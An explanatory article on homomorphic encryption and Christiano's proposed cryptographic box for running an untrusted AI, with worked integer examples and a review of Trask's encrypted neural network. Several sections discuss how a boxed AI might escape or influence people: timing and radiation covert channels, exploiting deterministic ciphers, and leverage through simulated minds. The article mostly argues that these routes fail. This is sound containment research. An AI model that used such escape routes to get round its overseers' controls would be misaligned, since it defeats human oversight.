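# Homomorphic encryption and cryptographic boxes for untrusted AI

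## Confining an AI, and how homomorphic encryption works

A cryptographic box is a set-up in which an untrusted program runs only in encrypted form and people decrypt only a chosen output. It is a proposed way to get answers from an untrusted AI. Such an AI might be able to prove a theorem or design a drug, but somebody has to run it to find out, and any computer that runs it gives it some contact with the world. The computer has files, other programs that share its processor, and perhaps a network connection. It draws power and gives off heat and radio waves, and at the end a person reads its screen. Ordinary isolation cuts these contacts one at a time. A cryptographic box instead encrypts everything the AI does on the computer, so that the host (the computer and its operators, who run the computation without the decryption key) cannot read any of it. It uses fully homomorphic encryption,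 or FHE, which lets anyone compute any function on encrypted data and obtain an encrypted result. Cryptographers developed FHE to let people rent computing power from a company without showing the company their data.

### The confinement problem

Concern about programs that leak data long predates concern about AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The program could write the data to a file or send it in a message. It could also open and close a file in a pattern that a second program reads as bits by repeatedly trying to open the same file. Or it could alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, sending a signal that another program detects through changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called routes of this last kind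 covert channels. He pointed out that a suitable code can get the message through however faint the effect is, as long as it is not zero.

Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would stop the leaks. Lampson thought this quite impractical, because even a request to the operating system counts as a call. His alternative was to list every channel and have the operating system force the program's use of each into a pattern the customer had fixed beforehand, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. He conceded that nobody was likely to find a rigorous way of listing all the channels in a system of even moderate complexity. This problem matters more when the confined program may be better than its keepers at finding channels. Encryption partly avoids the need for a complete list, because it matters less which channels exist if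 whatever reaches them is already unreadable.

### Public keys and the guessing game

Encryption turns readable data, the plaintext, into scrambled data, the ciphertext. In the older kind of cipher, one key both encrypts and decrypts, so anyone who can encrypt can also decrypt. Public-key encryption uses two keys. The owner publishes the public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps the secret key, which is the only key that can decrypt. Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* compares the public key to an open padlock that the owner hands out. Anyone can use the padlock to lock a box, but only the owner can open it.

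Calling a cipher secure requires some statement of what an attacker must fail to do. Failing to recover the whole message is too weak a test, since an attacker who learns half of it has learned a great deal. Cryptographers use a guessing game instead:

1. The attacker receives the public key and picks any two messages of equal length.
2. A referee tosses a coin, encrypts one of the two messages and hands over the ciphertext.
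3. The attacker guesses which message it was.

Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so if an attacker succeeds with probability 1/2 + ε, then ε is the attacker's advantage. The security parameter, λ, sets the length of the keys. The cipher passes if every attacker with feasible computing power has a negligible advantage, which roughly means one that shrinks faster than 1/λᵏ for every fixed k as λ grows. This property is called computational secrecy. Perfect secrecy would also hold against attackers with unlimited computing power, but no public-key scheme can have it, because such an attacker can try all the secret keys until one fits the public key.

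If a cipher always turned the same message into the same ciphertext, the attacker could win the game every time by encrypting both candidate messages with the public key and comparing the results with the ciphertext they were given. A secure public-key cipher must therefore mix in randomness, so that each message has an enormous number of possible ciphertexts. The worked example below depends on this randomness. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced encryption of this kind in the early 1980s, according to *Alice and Bob in Cipherspace* (2012), a general introduction to the subject in American Scientist.

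### What "homomorphic" adds

With most ciphers, computing on ciphertext destroys the message. *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough*, a sceptical commentary on IBM's publicity for the first FHE scheme, gives the example of AES, the standard cipher for everyday data. If you multiply an AES ciphertext by 2 and decrypt the product, you get gibberish. In a homomorphic scheme, operations on ciphertexts correspond to operations on the underlying plaintexts. Logarithms behave similarly, since adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product.

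Partial versions of the property appeared early. In its basic form, RSA, the first public-key system, lets anyone multiply two encrypted numbers but not add them. In 1978 Ron Rivest, Len Adleman and Michael Dertouzos asked whether a secure scheme could permit general computation, and nobody found one for thirty years. Even in 2005, one of the best schemes, by Dan Boneh, Eu-Jin Goh and Kobbi Nissim, allowed any number of additions followed by only one multiplication. Craig Gentry, then a graduate student at Stanford, produced the first fully homomorphic scheme in 2009.

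A homomorphic encryption scheme has a fourth procedure, evaluation, besides key generation, encryption and decryption. Evaluation takes the public key, a function and some ciphertexts, and returns an encryption of the function's output on the underlying data. Gentry also requires the result to be no larger, and no harder to decrypt, than a fresh ciphertext, however long the computation was. Without this condition, the host could attach a description of the function to the unchanged ciphertexts and leave the key holder to decrypt them and compute the function.

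Being able to compute on encrypted data makes a cipher easier to break if its encryption uses no randomness. Gentry cites attacks that break any deterministic fully homomorphic scheme faster than brute force, and efficiently on a quantum computer. Those attacks do not work on schemes that pass the guessing game. Evaluation uses only public information, so the attacker in the game could already run it, and a proof that the attacker loses covers that case too.

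### A worked example with whole numbers

Gentry's first scheme used geometry in many dimensions. van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2010), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, found one that needs only school arithmetic. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, choose a small random number r and a large random number q and compute

c = m + 2r + pq.

The ciphertext c is therefore close to a multiple of p, and the difference, m + 2r, is the noise. Decrypting c means finding its distance from the nearest multiple of p and checking whether that distance is even or odd. Since 2r is always even, an odd distance means that the bit was 1.

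Suppose p = 1001 and we encrypt the bit 1 twice. With r = 3 and q = 7, the ciphertext is 1 + 6 + 7007 = 7014. With r = −2 and q = 5, it is 1 − 4 + 5005 = 5002. The host does not know p but can add or multiply the two ciphertexts.

| | Ciphertext | Nearest multiple of 1001 | Noise | Decrypts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 7,014 | 7,007 | 7 | 1 |
| Second bit | 5,002 | 5,005 | −3 | 1 |
| Sum | 12,016 | 12,012 | 4 | 0 |
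| Product | 35,084,028 | 35,084,049 | −21 | 1 |

The sum decrypts to the XOR of the two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The product decrypts to their AND, which is 1 only when both are. Here both bits are 1, so the AND is 1 and the XOR is 0, which together make the binary number 10, or two. The host has added 1 and 1 without learning what it was adding.

The noise keeps the messages secret, but it also causes trouble later. Without it, the ciphertexts would be exact multiples of the key, such as 7007 and 5005, and Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor would recover the key, 1001, in a few steps. With the noise, the ciphertexts are 7014 and 5002, and the algorithm returns 2, which is useless to the attacker. Recovering the key p from many numbers near its multiples is called the approximate common divisor problem. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that any method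 of winning the guessing game against their scheme could be used to solve this problem.

So far, the person encrypting needs p. To make a public-key version, the owner publishes a list of encryptions of zero, and anyone can encrypt a bit by adding a random selection from the list to it. For example, if the list contains 3005 and 4008, whose noises are 2 and 4, someone can encrypt 1 without knowing that p is 1001 by computing 1 + 3005 + 4008 = 7014, which is the first ciphertext above.

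A key as small as 1001 is not secure, because only 256 odd numbers have ten binary digits and an attacker can try them all. In the setting that van Dijk and colleagues suggest, the key has about λ² binary digits and each published number has about λ⁵. For λ = 100, ignoring slower-growing factors, the key has ten thousand binary digits and one encrypted bit takes more than a gigabyte of ciphertext. The scheme is impractical for real computations, but every part of it is easy to see.

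### From two gates to any program

XOR and AND are enough to build every other logical operation. NOT x is x XOR 1, and x OR y is x XOR y XOR (x AND y). Engineers combine these operations into adders, multipliers and whole processors. In FHE, a circuit is a program written as a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. Gentry notes that a program which takes T steps on a simple theoretical computer becomes a circuit of at most about T log T gates, up to a constant factor, so the translation is always possible and, in principle, doesn't make the program prohibitively large.

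Programs branch when they test a value and do one thing or another depending on the result. The host cannot follow a branch because it cannot see the value, so the circuit computes both outcomes and selects one by arithmetic. If s is the encrypted result of the test, then s·a + (1 − s)·b equals a when s is 1 and b when s is 0. The host performs the same steps in either case.

That uniformity makes encrypted computation wasteful. To find a name in a sorted list of a million entries, an ordinary program looks at about twenty of them. An encrypted search has to process all million, since skipping an entry would reveal to the host that the entry did not matter. The output length also has to be fixed in advance, so short answers are padded and long ones truncated. For the same reason, a program that would normally stop when it found its answer must run for a preset number of steps. This bears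 directly on Lampson's problem. The host performs the same sequence of operations whatever the encrypted program is computing, so the program cannot signal by varying that sequence.

### Why noise limits a computation

Adding ciphertexts adds their noise, which does little harm. Multiplying them multiplies their noise, as 7 and −3 became −21 above, and decryption stays reliable only while the noise is smaller than half the key, here 500.5. Multiplying the product by itself gives a noise of 441, so the result still decrypts correctly to 1. Multiplying that result by the first ciphertext gives a noise of 3087. The nearest multiple of 1001 is now 3003, which is 84 away, and because 84 is even, the ciphertext decrypts to 0 instead of 1, with no sign in the ciphertext that the answer is wrong.

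Larger keys postpone the failure but don't prevent it. If fresh noise has N binary digits, the noise in a product of d fresh ciphertexts has about dN digits, so a key of P digits allows roughly P/N factors. Gentry uses N = λ and P = λ², which gives a limit of about a hundred factors when λ = 100. Multiplying the ciphertexts in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, reaches that limit in fewer than seven rounds. The limit applies to a circuit's depth, the largest number of successive multiplications on any path through it, so a very wide circuit can still work. A scheme with such a limit is called somewhat homomorphic. So few rounds are enough for a keyword search but not for an AI.

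### Bootstrapping

Decryption removes all the noise because it returns only the plaintext bit. Someone with the secret key could therefore refresh a noisy ciphertext by decrypting it and encrypting the result again. The host doesn't have the secret key and must not get it. In 2009, Gentry proposed letting the host run the decryption procedure *under encryption* instead.

The owner makes two pairs of keys and publishes the first secret key encrypted under the second public key. The host holds a noisy ciphertext that encrypts m under the first key. It treats the digits of that ciphertext as ordinary data and encrypts them under the second key, so m is now encrypted twice. Decryption is a function of a ciphertext and a secret key, and the host now has both in encrypted form, so it can evaluate the decryption circuit on them. This removes the inner layer of encryption while the outer layer stays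 in place, leaving m encrypted under the second key.

Removing the old layer of encryption also removes its noise. Evaluating the decryption circuit adds some noise to the new ciphertext, but the amount depends only on that circuit, not on how noisy the old ciphertext was. If this leaves room for one more addition or multiplication, the host can do one operation, refresh the ciphertext, and repeat indefinitely. This refreshing step is called bootstrapping. Gentry compares it to a jeweller's staff working through the gloves of sealed gloveboxes. The gloves stiffen after a minute, so the worker puts the box inside a second box that already contains the key to the first, opens the first box there, and carries on with fresh gloves.

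Publishing encrypted secret keys is provably safe when they form a chain, each encrypted under the next, because the encrypted key digits look just like encryptions of zeros to an attacker in the guessing game. Van Dijk and colleagues state that an attack with advantage ε on a chain of d levels yields an attack on the underlying scheme with advantage of at least ε/(ℓd), where ℓ is the length of the secret key. The chain must be as long as the computation is deep, which is inconvenient, so most designers prefer a single key encrypted under itself. This requires a further assumption, circular security, which is hard to prove, though nobody knows how to break it for the usual schemes.

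The decryption circuit must also fit within the depth limit. In the integer scheme it does not, because decrypting means dividing the ciphertext by p, and long division is a deep computation. Gentry solved this by moving most of the work to the host, which does not have the key. The owner publishes a long list of fractions and keeps secret which few of them add up to 1/p. Before decryption, the host multiplies the ciphertext by every fraction on the list. Decryption then only has to add up the products for the secret fractions, which is shallow enough. The published list is a hint about the key, so security now also depends on how hard it is to find a small subset with a given sum.

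### Learning with errors and the schemes in use

Today's schemes keep this plan but mostly rest on a different problem, learning with errors. Someone holds a few secret whole numbers and gives out equations about them, each slightly wrong. Suppose the secrets are x = 3 and y = 5, and all arithmetic wraps around at 17, like a clock with 17 hours. The true value of 2x + 7y is 7, and the published value might be 8. The true value of 4x + y is 0, and the published value might be 16, one step back. With exact equations, anyone could find x and y by the elimination method taught in school. With errors, each elimination step combines the errors of several equations, and when there are hundreds of unknowns, the combined error soon makes the result useless. American Scientist describes the task more loosely, as solving a system in which some of the equations are false, but in the version used for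 FHE nearly all of them are slightly wrong.

Encrypting a bit means taking a fresh equation of this kind and adding to its published value nothing for a 0 or half the clock face for a 1. The key holder, who knows x and y, subtracts the true value and checks whether the remainder is near zero or near the half-way mark. Everyone else sees a number that looks random. Adding two ciphertexts adds their bits and their errors, so noise behaves much as it did with 1001. Learning with errors is closely tied to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard, even for quantum computers, though they have not proved it.

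Zvika Brakerski and Vinod Vaikuntanathan built an FHE scheme on this problem and then, with Gentry, changed how it handles noise. After each multiplication, the host scales down both the ciphertext and the clock face, which also shrinks the noise. The number of digits needed then grows in proportion to the depth of the computation, instead of doubling with every level. A designer who knows the depth beforehand can choose large enough keys and may never need to bootstrap.

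The main families differ in the kind of data they suit.

- **BGV and BFV**, named after their designers' initials, compute exactly on whole numbers and pack thousands of them into one ciphertext, so that a single operation acts on all of them. They are good for counting, database queries and other exact arithmetic. Comparing two numbers is awkward in them.
- **CKKS**, also named after its designers, computes on decimal numbers and treats the noise as one more rounding error. Since neural networks tolerate rounding and consist largely of multiplications and additions on long rows of decimals, CKKS is a common choice for them. Steps that are neither, such as setting negative values to zero, need an approximation by a polynomial.
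- **TFHE** works on single bits or very small whole numbers. It bootstraps each ciphertext quickly and can look up a value in a small table during the same step, which makes it the natural choice for comparisons and yes-or-no logic. It packs data poorly, so large-scale arithmetic is slow.

Software can also convert ciphertexts from one family to another in the middle of a computation.

### The program as encrypted data

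The encryption described so far hides the data but not the function, so the host knows which circuit it is evaluating. This seems to be the reverse of what confining an AI requires, because the AI is the program that has to be hidden.

Computer scientists have long known that a program can be data for another program, and this closes the gap. An interpreter is a program that takes a second program's text and input and carries out the instructions one by one. The interpreter can be short, public and thoroughly inspected. If the host evaluates the interpreter's circuit on encryptions of the AI's code and the question, it obtains an encryption of the AI's answer. Gentry describes a smaller example of the same idea, in which a customer encrypts the description of a search as well as the files, so that the company doing the search does not know what it is looking for. The host still learns an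 upper limit on the length of the code and the number of steps it ran. It does not learn what the code is, because the two messages in the guessing game can be two programs.

The construction is more direct for a neural network. What a network has learned is stored in its weights, a long list of numbers, and the procedure that applies them to an input is a short, regular series of multiplications and additions. That procedure can serve as the public interpreter, with the weights as the encrypted input. *Building Safe A.I*, a tutorial on encrypted deep learning, proposes this design. The first benefit it gives is commercial, since a company could train a valuable network on machines it does not control without anyone stealing the result. The network's predictions also come out encrypted, and whoever holds the secret key decides which ones to decrypt.

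Encrypting a program in this way differs from obfuscating it. An obfuscated program hides its workings but gives readable answers to anyone who runs it, and cryptographers proved in 2001 that no method can do this for every program in the strongest sense of hiding. That result doesn't apply to a homomorphically encrypted program, because its answers stay encrypted too. The host can run the AI indefinitely and still hold only ciphertext, so someone with the secret key has to decide what to decrypt.

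## Running an encrypted AI and releasing one checked answer

*Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) proposed a procedure for deciding what to decrypt. Its example is Hal, a design for an AI that can improve its own code and might do enormous damage if run without safeguards. Hal's owners want it to write a second AI that is "certifiably friendly", Christiano's term for a program from a class whose good behaviour software can verify automatically. A simple program called the arbiter tests whatever Hal produces, and people can read the output only if it passes. Christiano later commented that he still thought the cryptography was fine, but that he no longer endorsed the proposal or found it interesting.

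### The protocol

The protocol involves a key holder, who has the secret key, and the host, which has the computing power. The steps below expand on Christiano's brief description.

1. The key holder generates a public key and a secret key on a computer with no connection to the host. The host receives the public key, together with the encrypted copy of the secret key that bootstrapping requires. The secret key stays with the key holder.
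2. The key holder encrypts Hal's code and the data it will work on, using fresh random numbers, and then erases those numbers. The host receives only ciphertext. The key holder still has the readable code but never runs it.
3. The host evaluates the interpreter on this ciphertext for a preset number of steps. Hal's memory, intermediate results and answer exist only as ciphertext on the host's machine, and the key holder receives nothing.
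4. The host keeps the ciphertext of the answer, which has an agreed length, and deletes the rest of Hal.
5. The host evaluates the arbiter's circuit on the encrypted answer. The arbiter's code is public, but the host can read neither the answer nor the verdict. It now holds one more ciphertext, which encrypts 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
6. The host sends that single ciphertext to the key holder, who decrypts it. On a fail, everyone stops. They do not learn whether Hal refused, ran out of time or lacked the ability.
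7. On a pass, the host runs the approved program under encryption, just as it ran Hal, and sends the key holder the ciphertext of the program's message. The key holder decrypts the message and nothing else.

Readers objected that nobody knew how to write a test for friendliness. Christiano agreed that writing one was probably very difficult and pointed to easier uses, such as problems with a single answer that a program can check. Suppose the question is which two prime numbers, smaller first, multiply to give 8,051. The arbiter reads two numbers from Hal's output, confirms that both are greater than 1 and in the right order, and multiplies them. Only 83 and 97 pass. Hal can give that answer or withhold it, but it can't vary the wording to hide anything else. In this version, the last step is just to decrypt the two numbers.

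The arbiter runs under encryption because an ordinary program would need the answer in plaintext to compare it with the question, and Hal might have written a string that exploits a bug in the program or its computer. Under encryption, the machine that runs the arbiter handles only ciphertext. The arbiter is a fixed circuit with an input of fixed length, and Christiano argued that people can already prove how programs this simple will behave. Deleting Hal before the check prevents it from responding and leaves less for a curious key holder to decrypt later.

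Hal is a design that nobody has run, but a neural network acquires its abilities through training, which means running it many times. If its makers train it in plaintext and encrypt it afterwards, the box protects them only from what the network does once encrypted. For the protection Christiano describes to cover training too, they would have to train the network under encryption.

### Encrypting a program and obfuscating it

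Several of the post's readers doubted that the host could run a program it could not read. One accepted that the host could perform any operation on encrypted data, but thought it would still have to know which operation it was performing. The interpreter removes that difficulty, because the host can select an operation in the same way as it selects the outcome of a branch. Let a and b be two encrypted bits and let k be a third encrypted bit, taken from the program's code. The host computes

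k·(a AND b) + (1 − k)·(a XOR b).

The result is a AND b when k is 1 and a XOR b when k is 0, and the encryption hides from the host which gate it evaluated. More encrypted bits can select which earlier results go into each gate, and a large enough public circuit of this kind can run any program up to a given size. Christiano suggested a more convenient option, an interpreter for the programming language Lisp that takes the AI's code as encrypted input.

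Another reader cited a theorem by the computer scientist Boaz Barak and colleagues, which seemed to show that nobody can encrypt a program and let someone else run it. This is the 2001 result on obfuscation, which rules out an ideal obfuscator, one that could rewrite any program so that its text revealed nothing beyond its outputs. The main idea of the proof needs only two small programs:

- Program C contains two long random numbers, α and β. It returns β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise.
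- Program D contains the same two numbers. Its input is the text of another program. It runs that program on α and returns 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only submit inputs to C will almost certainly never try α, so they cannot tell C from a program that always returns 0. But anyone with the text of C, however thoroughly scrambled, can give it to D and get the answer 1, so the text reveals something that running the programs would not.

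The same trick fails against homomorphically encrypted programs. The host can evaluate D on C, but the result is an encryption of 1, which the host cannot distinguish from an encryption of 0. Christiano relied on this difference in his reply to the reader.

Obfuscation would still be useful if it were available, because an obfuscated program could contain the secret key and print only the answers the arbiter approved. The theorem rules out only an ideal obfuscator that works for every program. *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) surveyed the progress that followed a 2013 paper by Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and colleagues. Much of this work concerns a weaker property, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires only that two programs look alike once obfuscated if they have equal length and always give the same outputs for the same inputs. Christiano later called this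 the more natural tool for a box, though he expected it to be even less practical than homomorphic encryption.

### Why the run should have no detectable effect

If the host has no access to the secret key, Christiano argues, running Hal has "no computationally detectable effect on the rest of the world". The argument is a reduction, meaning that it turns any detectable effect into a way of winning the guessing game that defines secure encryption. An attacker who knew of such an effect could play as follows:

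1. Receive the public key and submit two programs of equal length, Hal and a harmless program padded with zeros.
2. Receive the ciphertext of one of them, chosen by a coin toss.
3. Run it exactly as the host would.
4. Look for the effect. If it occurs, guess Hal. Otherwise guess the harmless program.

The effect can be anything that a feasible test would pick up, from a faint pattern in radio waves to a city-wide power cut. If it follows a fraction a of Hal's runs and a fraction b of the harmless program's runs, the attacker wins with probability

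a/2 + (1 − b)/2 = 1/2 + (a − b)/2.

For example, if Hal caused a power cut in 30% of its runs and one happened to occur during 10% of the harmless program's runs, the attacker would guess correctly 60% of the time. Nobody can guess that well against a secure cipher, so a and b must be almost equal.

How close a and b must be depends on the length of the program, because the host receives a separate encryption of each bit. Changing one bit at a time would turn Hal's code into the harmless program through a sequence of intermediate programs. If the first and last programs had noticeably different effects, at least one pair of neighbours in the sequence would differ too, and an attacker could use that pair to gain an advantage against the encryption of a single bit. If the program has n bits and the advantage against each is at most ε, then a − b is at most 2nε. For a program of a trillion bits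 and an ε of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, this limit is less than two in a billion billion.

The attacker in this argument has to carry out Hal's entire encrypted run, so the key holder must choose keys that resist an attacker with at least as much computing power as the host uses. That could be a great deal if Hal runs for months in a data centre.

The argument doesn't depend on a list of covert channels like Lampson's, because any channel, even one nobody has thought of, would give the attacker a winning strategy. A comment defending the scheme lists the remaining risks: the proof could contain a mistake, physics could differ from what physicists believe, the underlying mathematical problem could be easier than it looks, or the keys could be too short. People could make all of these errors without any AI being involved, and the comment concludes, "There is no opportunity for an AI to outthink me if I am right."

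The argument compares two programs under the same conditions, so it doesn't cover effects that both would have, such as using electricity and heating the room. It also doesn't cover what people do because they know which program is in the box. One reader imagined Hal creating humanlike minds inside the computation and using their welfare as leverage over people outside. Christiano replied that an AI able to influence people without communicating with them could do so before anyone boxed it, or even built it. Another reader thought that actually running the AI would make the threat feel more real. Encryption cannot settle this disagreement, because the influence comes from what people believe about Hal rather than from anything the host's machine does.

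### What the argument assumes

The attacker in the guessing game never has the secret key, so the argument applies only while the key has no influence on the host. It stops applying when the key holder decrypts the arbiter's verdict and acts on it. Hal can then affect the world, but only by choosing between two courses of action that people settled in advance, one for a pass and one for a fail. The decrypted message in the last step lets Hal influence the world in many more ways, and protection then depends on how good the arbiter is. The computer that uses the key may also leak it through radio emissions, so disconnecting that computer from the network is not enough to isolate it.

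The random numbers used for encryption must be fresh and secret. If a generator produced them from something guessable, such as the computer's clock, an attacker could encrypt both candidate programs with every plausible starting value and see which ciphertext matched.

Running time and memory must not depend on anything the AI does. A reader suggested that Hal might send Morse code by alternating between pausing and computing, much like the signalling that worried Lampson. Christiano answered that a homomorphically encrypted computation cannot be given the ability to pause, because the host's work cannot vary with what the AI is thinking. However, impatient people could create the channel themselves. Suppose Hal sets an encrypted flag when it has finished, and the key holder decrypts the flag every hour for up to a thousand hours, stopping the run once the flag is set. Hal can then choose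 among about a thousand stopping times, which conveys about ten bits. Letting Hal request more memory in this way would create a similar channel.

Whether the evaluator must also be correct depends on the goal, but secrecy does not require it. Christiano points out that the security model treats the host running the encrypted program as an adversary, so the host can be arbitrarily faulty. An attacker in the guessing game could do anything a faulty host does with the public key and the ciphertexts. Even if a bug made the host execute some ciphertext as instructions, Hal could not choose those instructions.

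A trustworthy answer does require a correct evaluator. A host that makes mistakes may compute the wrong verdict and pass an answer that the arbiter would have rejected. A dishonest host could replace the verdict with one bit of Hal's unchecked answer, or with one digit of the encrypted secret key that it holds for bootstrapping. The key holder cannot tell these ciphertexts apart by looking at them. One remedy is for several independent hosts to run the same computation, and for the key holder to decrypt the result only if their final ciphertexts match digit for digit. This works because evaluation normally involves no new randomness.

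### What the AI could do from inside

The definition of secrecy concerns an observer outside the box who has the ciphertext and wants the plaintext. Hal is the encrypted message, so it already has the plaintext but has no way to influence the machine. One reader thought that Hal would simply break the encryption, since people designed the code and a superintelligence would be attacking it, but this mistakes Hal for the outside observer.

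Another reader imagined an AI noticing that a certain instruction gave off radiation and using it to tamper with a Wi-Fi signal. On an ordinary computer, a program determines which instructions the processor carries out. The host in a cryptographic box follows the same list of instructions whatever Hal does, so Hal's thoughts change only the digits in the ciphertexts. Those digits have small physical effects, because a processor draws slightly different amounts of current for different numbers. To use these effects, Hal would have to know which digits its thoughts produce.

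A reader then asked whether Hal could learn this from the public key. Hal could encrypt random messages until it found a ciphertext with a useful pattern, which would give it a channel to the outside. This would work against a cipher without randomness. Basic RSA encrypts a number by raising it to a published power and keeping the remainder after dividing by another published number. With a power of 17 and a divisor of 3,233, the message 65 always becomes 2,790. Hal would need to try only about 64 messages to find one whose ciphertext begins with six chosen binary digits, such as 001001. By storing such messages in its own memory, Hal could write patterns into the host's memory.

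The method fails with random encryption. Suppose Hal finds the numbers 3005 and 4008 in its data and recognises them as the public key from the earlier integer example. It can compute 1 + 3005 + 4008 = 7014, which is a valid encryption of 1. But 7014 is now a number in Hal's memory, and the host stores each of its binary digits as a separate ciphertext. Those ciphertexts depend on random numbers that the key holder used and erased, so making a ciphertext inside the box gives Hal no control over the ones outside. The reduction covers this case because the attacker sees the public key before choosing the two programs and can write it into either of them.

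If Hal did know the random numbers, it could compute its own ciphertexts, simulate the host and search for thoughts that produced the pattern it wanted. Someone replying in the thread therefore recommends drawing fresh randomness for each encryption from a quantum process, as safer than a software generator.

The encryption might also be weak, and Hal might discover how to break it. The reduction then gives no guarantee, because it assumes that no feasible attack exists, and an attacker could in principle run Hal in plaintext to find one. Hal would still have trouble using its discovery. Given the public key, it could calculate the secret key, but it would have no ciphertexts to decrypt. Even if it had the ones on the host's machine, decrypting them would only show it its own thoughts. The secret key would not reveal the random numbers used to encrypt its code, so it still could not predict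 the host's digits. Hal is also limited to a preset number of steps, and Christiano notes that an AI running on a classical computer is a classical program, so Hal could not carry out an attack that requires a quantum computer.

These are reasons to expect Hal to fail, but they don't prove that it will. They do suggest that a weakness in the encryption is more dangerous if someone outside the box finds it than if Hal does. A person or a second AI running unencrypted could use the same attack to read everything in the box, including any message Hal had left for them, without waiting for the arbiter.

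## What an encrypted AI can learn about the outside world

Christiano's Hal may read whatever its owners give it, and the box only prevents it from affecting anything outside. In his March 2017 blog tutorial *Building Safe A.I.*, machine-learning researcher Andrew Trask argued that encryption also hides the outside world from the AI. He included working code for a neural network that learns while encrypted.

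### Trask's encrypted network

Trask's program keeps the network's weights encrypted and leaves the training data readable. He began with a toy network that learns XOR, then trained another tiny network to judge whether IMDB film reviews were positive or negative. The second network takes a list of the words in a review, combines them in a layer of eight units (the default setting), and outputs a number that should be near 1 for a positive review and near 0 for a negative one. The program encrypts the starting weights with the public key. For each review, it computes an encrypted prediction, compares it with the correct label, and adjusts the encrypted weights to reduce the error.

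The cipher handles only whole numbers, so the program multiplies every decimal by a fixed factor. With a factor of 1,000, the product 0.2 × 0.5 becomes 200 × 500 = 100,000, and dividing by 1,000 twice gives 0.1.

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, was a harder problem. Encrypted arithmetic allows only addition and multiplication, so Trask replaced the sigmoid with the first four terms of its Taylor series, 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480. This approximation works only for small inputs.

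| x | Sigmoid | Four-term polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 5.656 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 190.5 |

*Private Deep Learning with MPC* (Dahl, 2017) repeated Trask's XOR experiment a month later, but split the data among several machines instead of using homomorphic encryption. With the same polynomial, the errors jumped from about 0.5 to more than 10²² within a hundred rounds of training, because the network feeds larger numbers into the sigmoid as its predictions become more confident. Dahl could not tell how Trask had avoided this, but guessed that small starting weights and small adjustments had kept the numbers low for the first few hundred rounds. With a polynomial fitted to the sigmoid over the whole range from −10 to 10, training remained stable for 10,000 rounds, and the network got seven of the eight possible inputs right.

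Trask's printed log for the film reviews stops after 1,042 reviews, 4.33% of the set. By then the network had judged 75.6% correctly, up from 65.3% after the first 101. It processed about two reviews a second, so one pass through the full set of some 24,000 would have taken more than three hours. The program scored each review before learning from it, but it had already used the labels of the whole training set to choose its vocabulary, which probably inflated its accuracy. Trask gave no accuracy for separate test reviews. He also decrypted every prediction during training to watch the network's progress, so the secret key was in the same program as the encrypted network, which a real box could not allow.

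### The cipher he used

Trask thought the best schemes were probably YASHE and FV (now better known as BFV). To keep the tutorial simple, he used one from Zhou and Wornell's *Efficient Homomorphic Encryption on Integer Vectors and Its Applications* (2014), which he warned was possibly less secure. It encrypts a list of integers at once. To decrypt, the key holder multiplies the ciphertext by the secret key, which gives the message times a large fixed number w, plus some noise, and then divides by w and rounds. If w is 100 and the noise is 3, the message 7 comes out as 703, and dividing by 100 gives 7.03, which rounds to 7. The scheme can only compute polynomials up to a limited degree, so it is not fully homomorphic.

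Bogos, Gaspoz and Vaudenay (2016) had already broken the scheme, publishing three attacks in *Cryptanalysis of a Homomorphic Encryption Scheme* seven months before Trask's tutorial. Their description of the scheme also reveals a more basic fault. The sender encrypts a message by multiplying the public key by the message's binary digits, without adding fresh randomness. The same message under the same key therefore always gives the same ciphertext, so the scheme fails the guessing game. A list of zeros even encrypts to a list of zeros. Christiano's argument that an encrypted run has no detectable effect cannot work with such a cipher.

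The attacks recover whole messages and keys. If someone sends the same message to enough people, each with a different public key, an eavesdropper can find the message by solving ordinary linear equations. An attacker who obtains encryptions of a secret number plus various chosen amounts can work out the number. An attacker who can have chosen ciphertexts decrypted can recover the secret key. Bogos and colleagues did this in tests with Zhou and Wornell's proposed settings. This last attack alone would not be enough to reject the scheme, since anyone with unlimited access to decryption could also extract the key of a bootstrapped scheme by submitting the encrypted copy of that key. But the first two attacks need no decryptions.

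The public-key code in Trask's tutorial is weaker still. It draws each noise value between 0 and 1 and drops everything after the decimal point, so the noise is always zero and the public key becomes a set of exact equations. For example, if the secret number is 7, the public key might contain a random 4 and the value 1 − 7 × 4 = −27. Anyone can calculate that (1 + 27)/4 = 7.

Trask pointed out that his idea would work with any scheme that can add and multiply, so these faults do not undermine it. Because of them, though, his program shows only that the arithmetic of training can be done on encrypted weights. Later work has used larger networks, but usually for a different purpose. *An End-to-End Homomorphically Encrypted Neural Network* (2025), for instance, adapts a small language model to judge the sentiment of encrypted text, which protects the text from whoever runs the network. It reports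 accuracy comparable to that of an ordinary network.

### Whether the world looks encrypted from inside

Writers on AI safety took up Trask's tutorial as a way to confine an AI. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* quotes a literature review that cites it for this purpose. Trask argued that the entire outside world is also encrypted from the encrypted AI's perspective, and that without the secret key the AI can only "predict jibberish".

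An encrypted AI has no camera or network connection of its own. It reads only what somebody feeds into the computation, and nobody can read its output until the key holder decrypts it. If the host fed it data encrypted under an unrelated key, the AI would see numbers that looked random.

However, encryption does not restrict what people put into the box. Anyone may have the public key, which is all they need to supply an input, although they need the secret key to read an output. In Trask's demonstration, the film reviews are ordinary text, and the program combines them directly with the encrypted weights.

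An encrypted AI computes with the same readable values as an unencrypted copy given the same inputs. In the integer example with the key 1001, the host stores 7,014 where the program has a 1. If an encrypted program checks whether its input contains the word "London", it gets a 1 when the word is there and continues accordingly. The encrypted AI therefore learns from a newspaper whatever the copy would learn.

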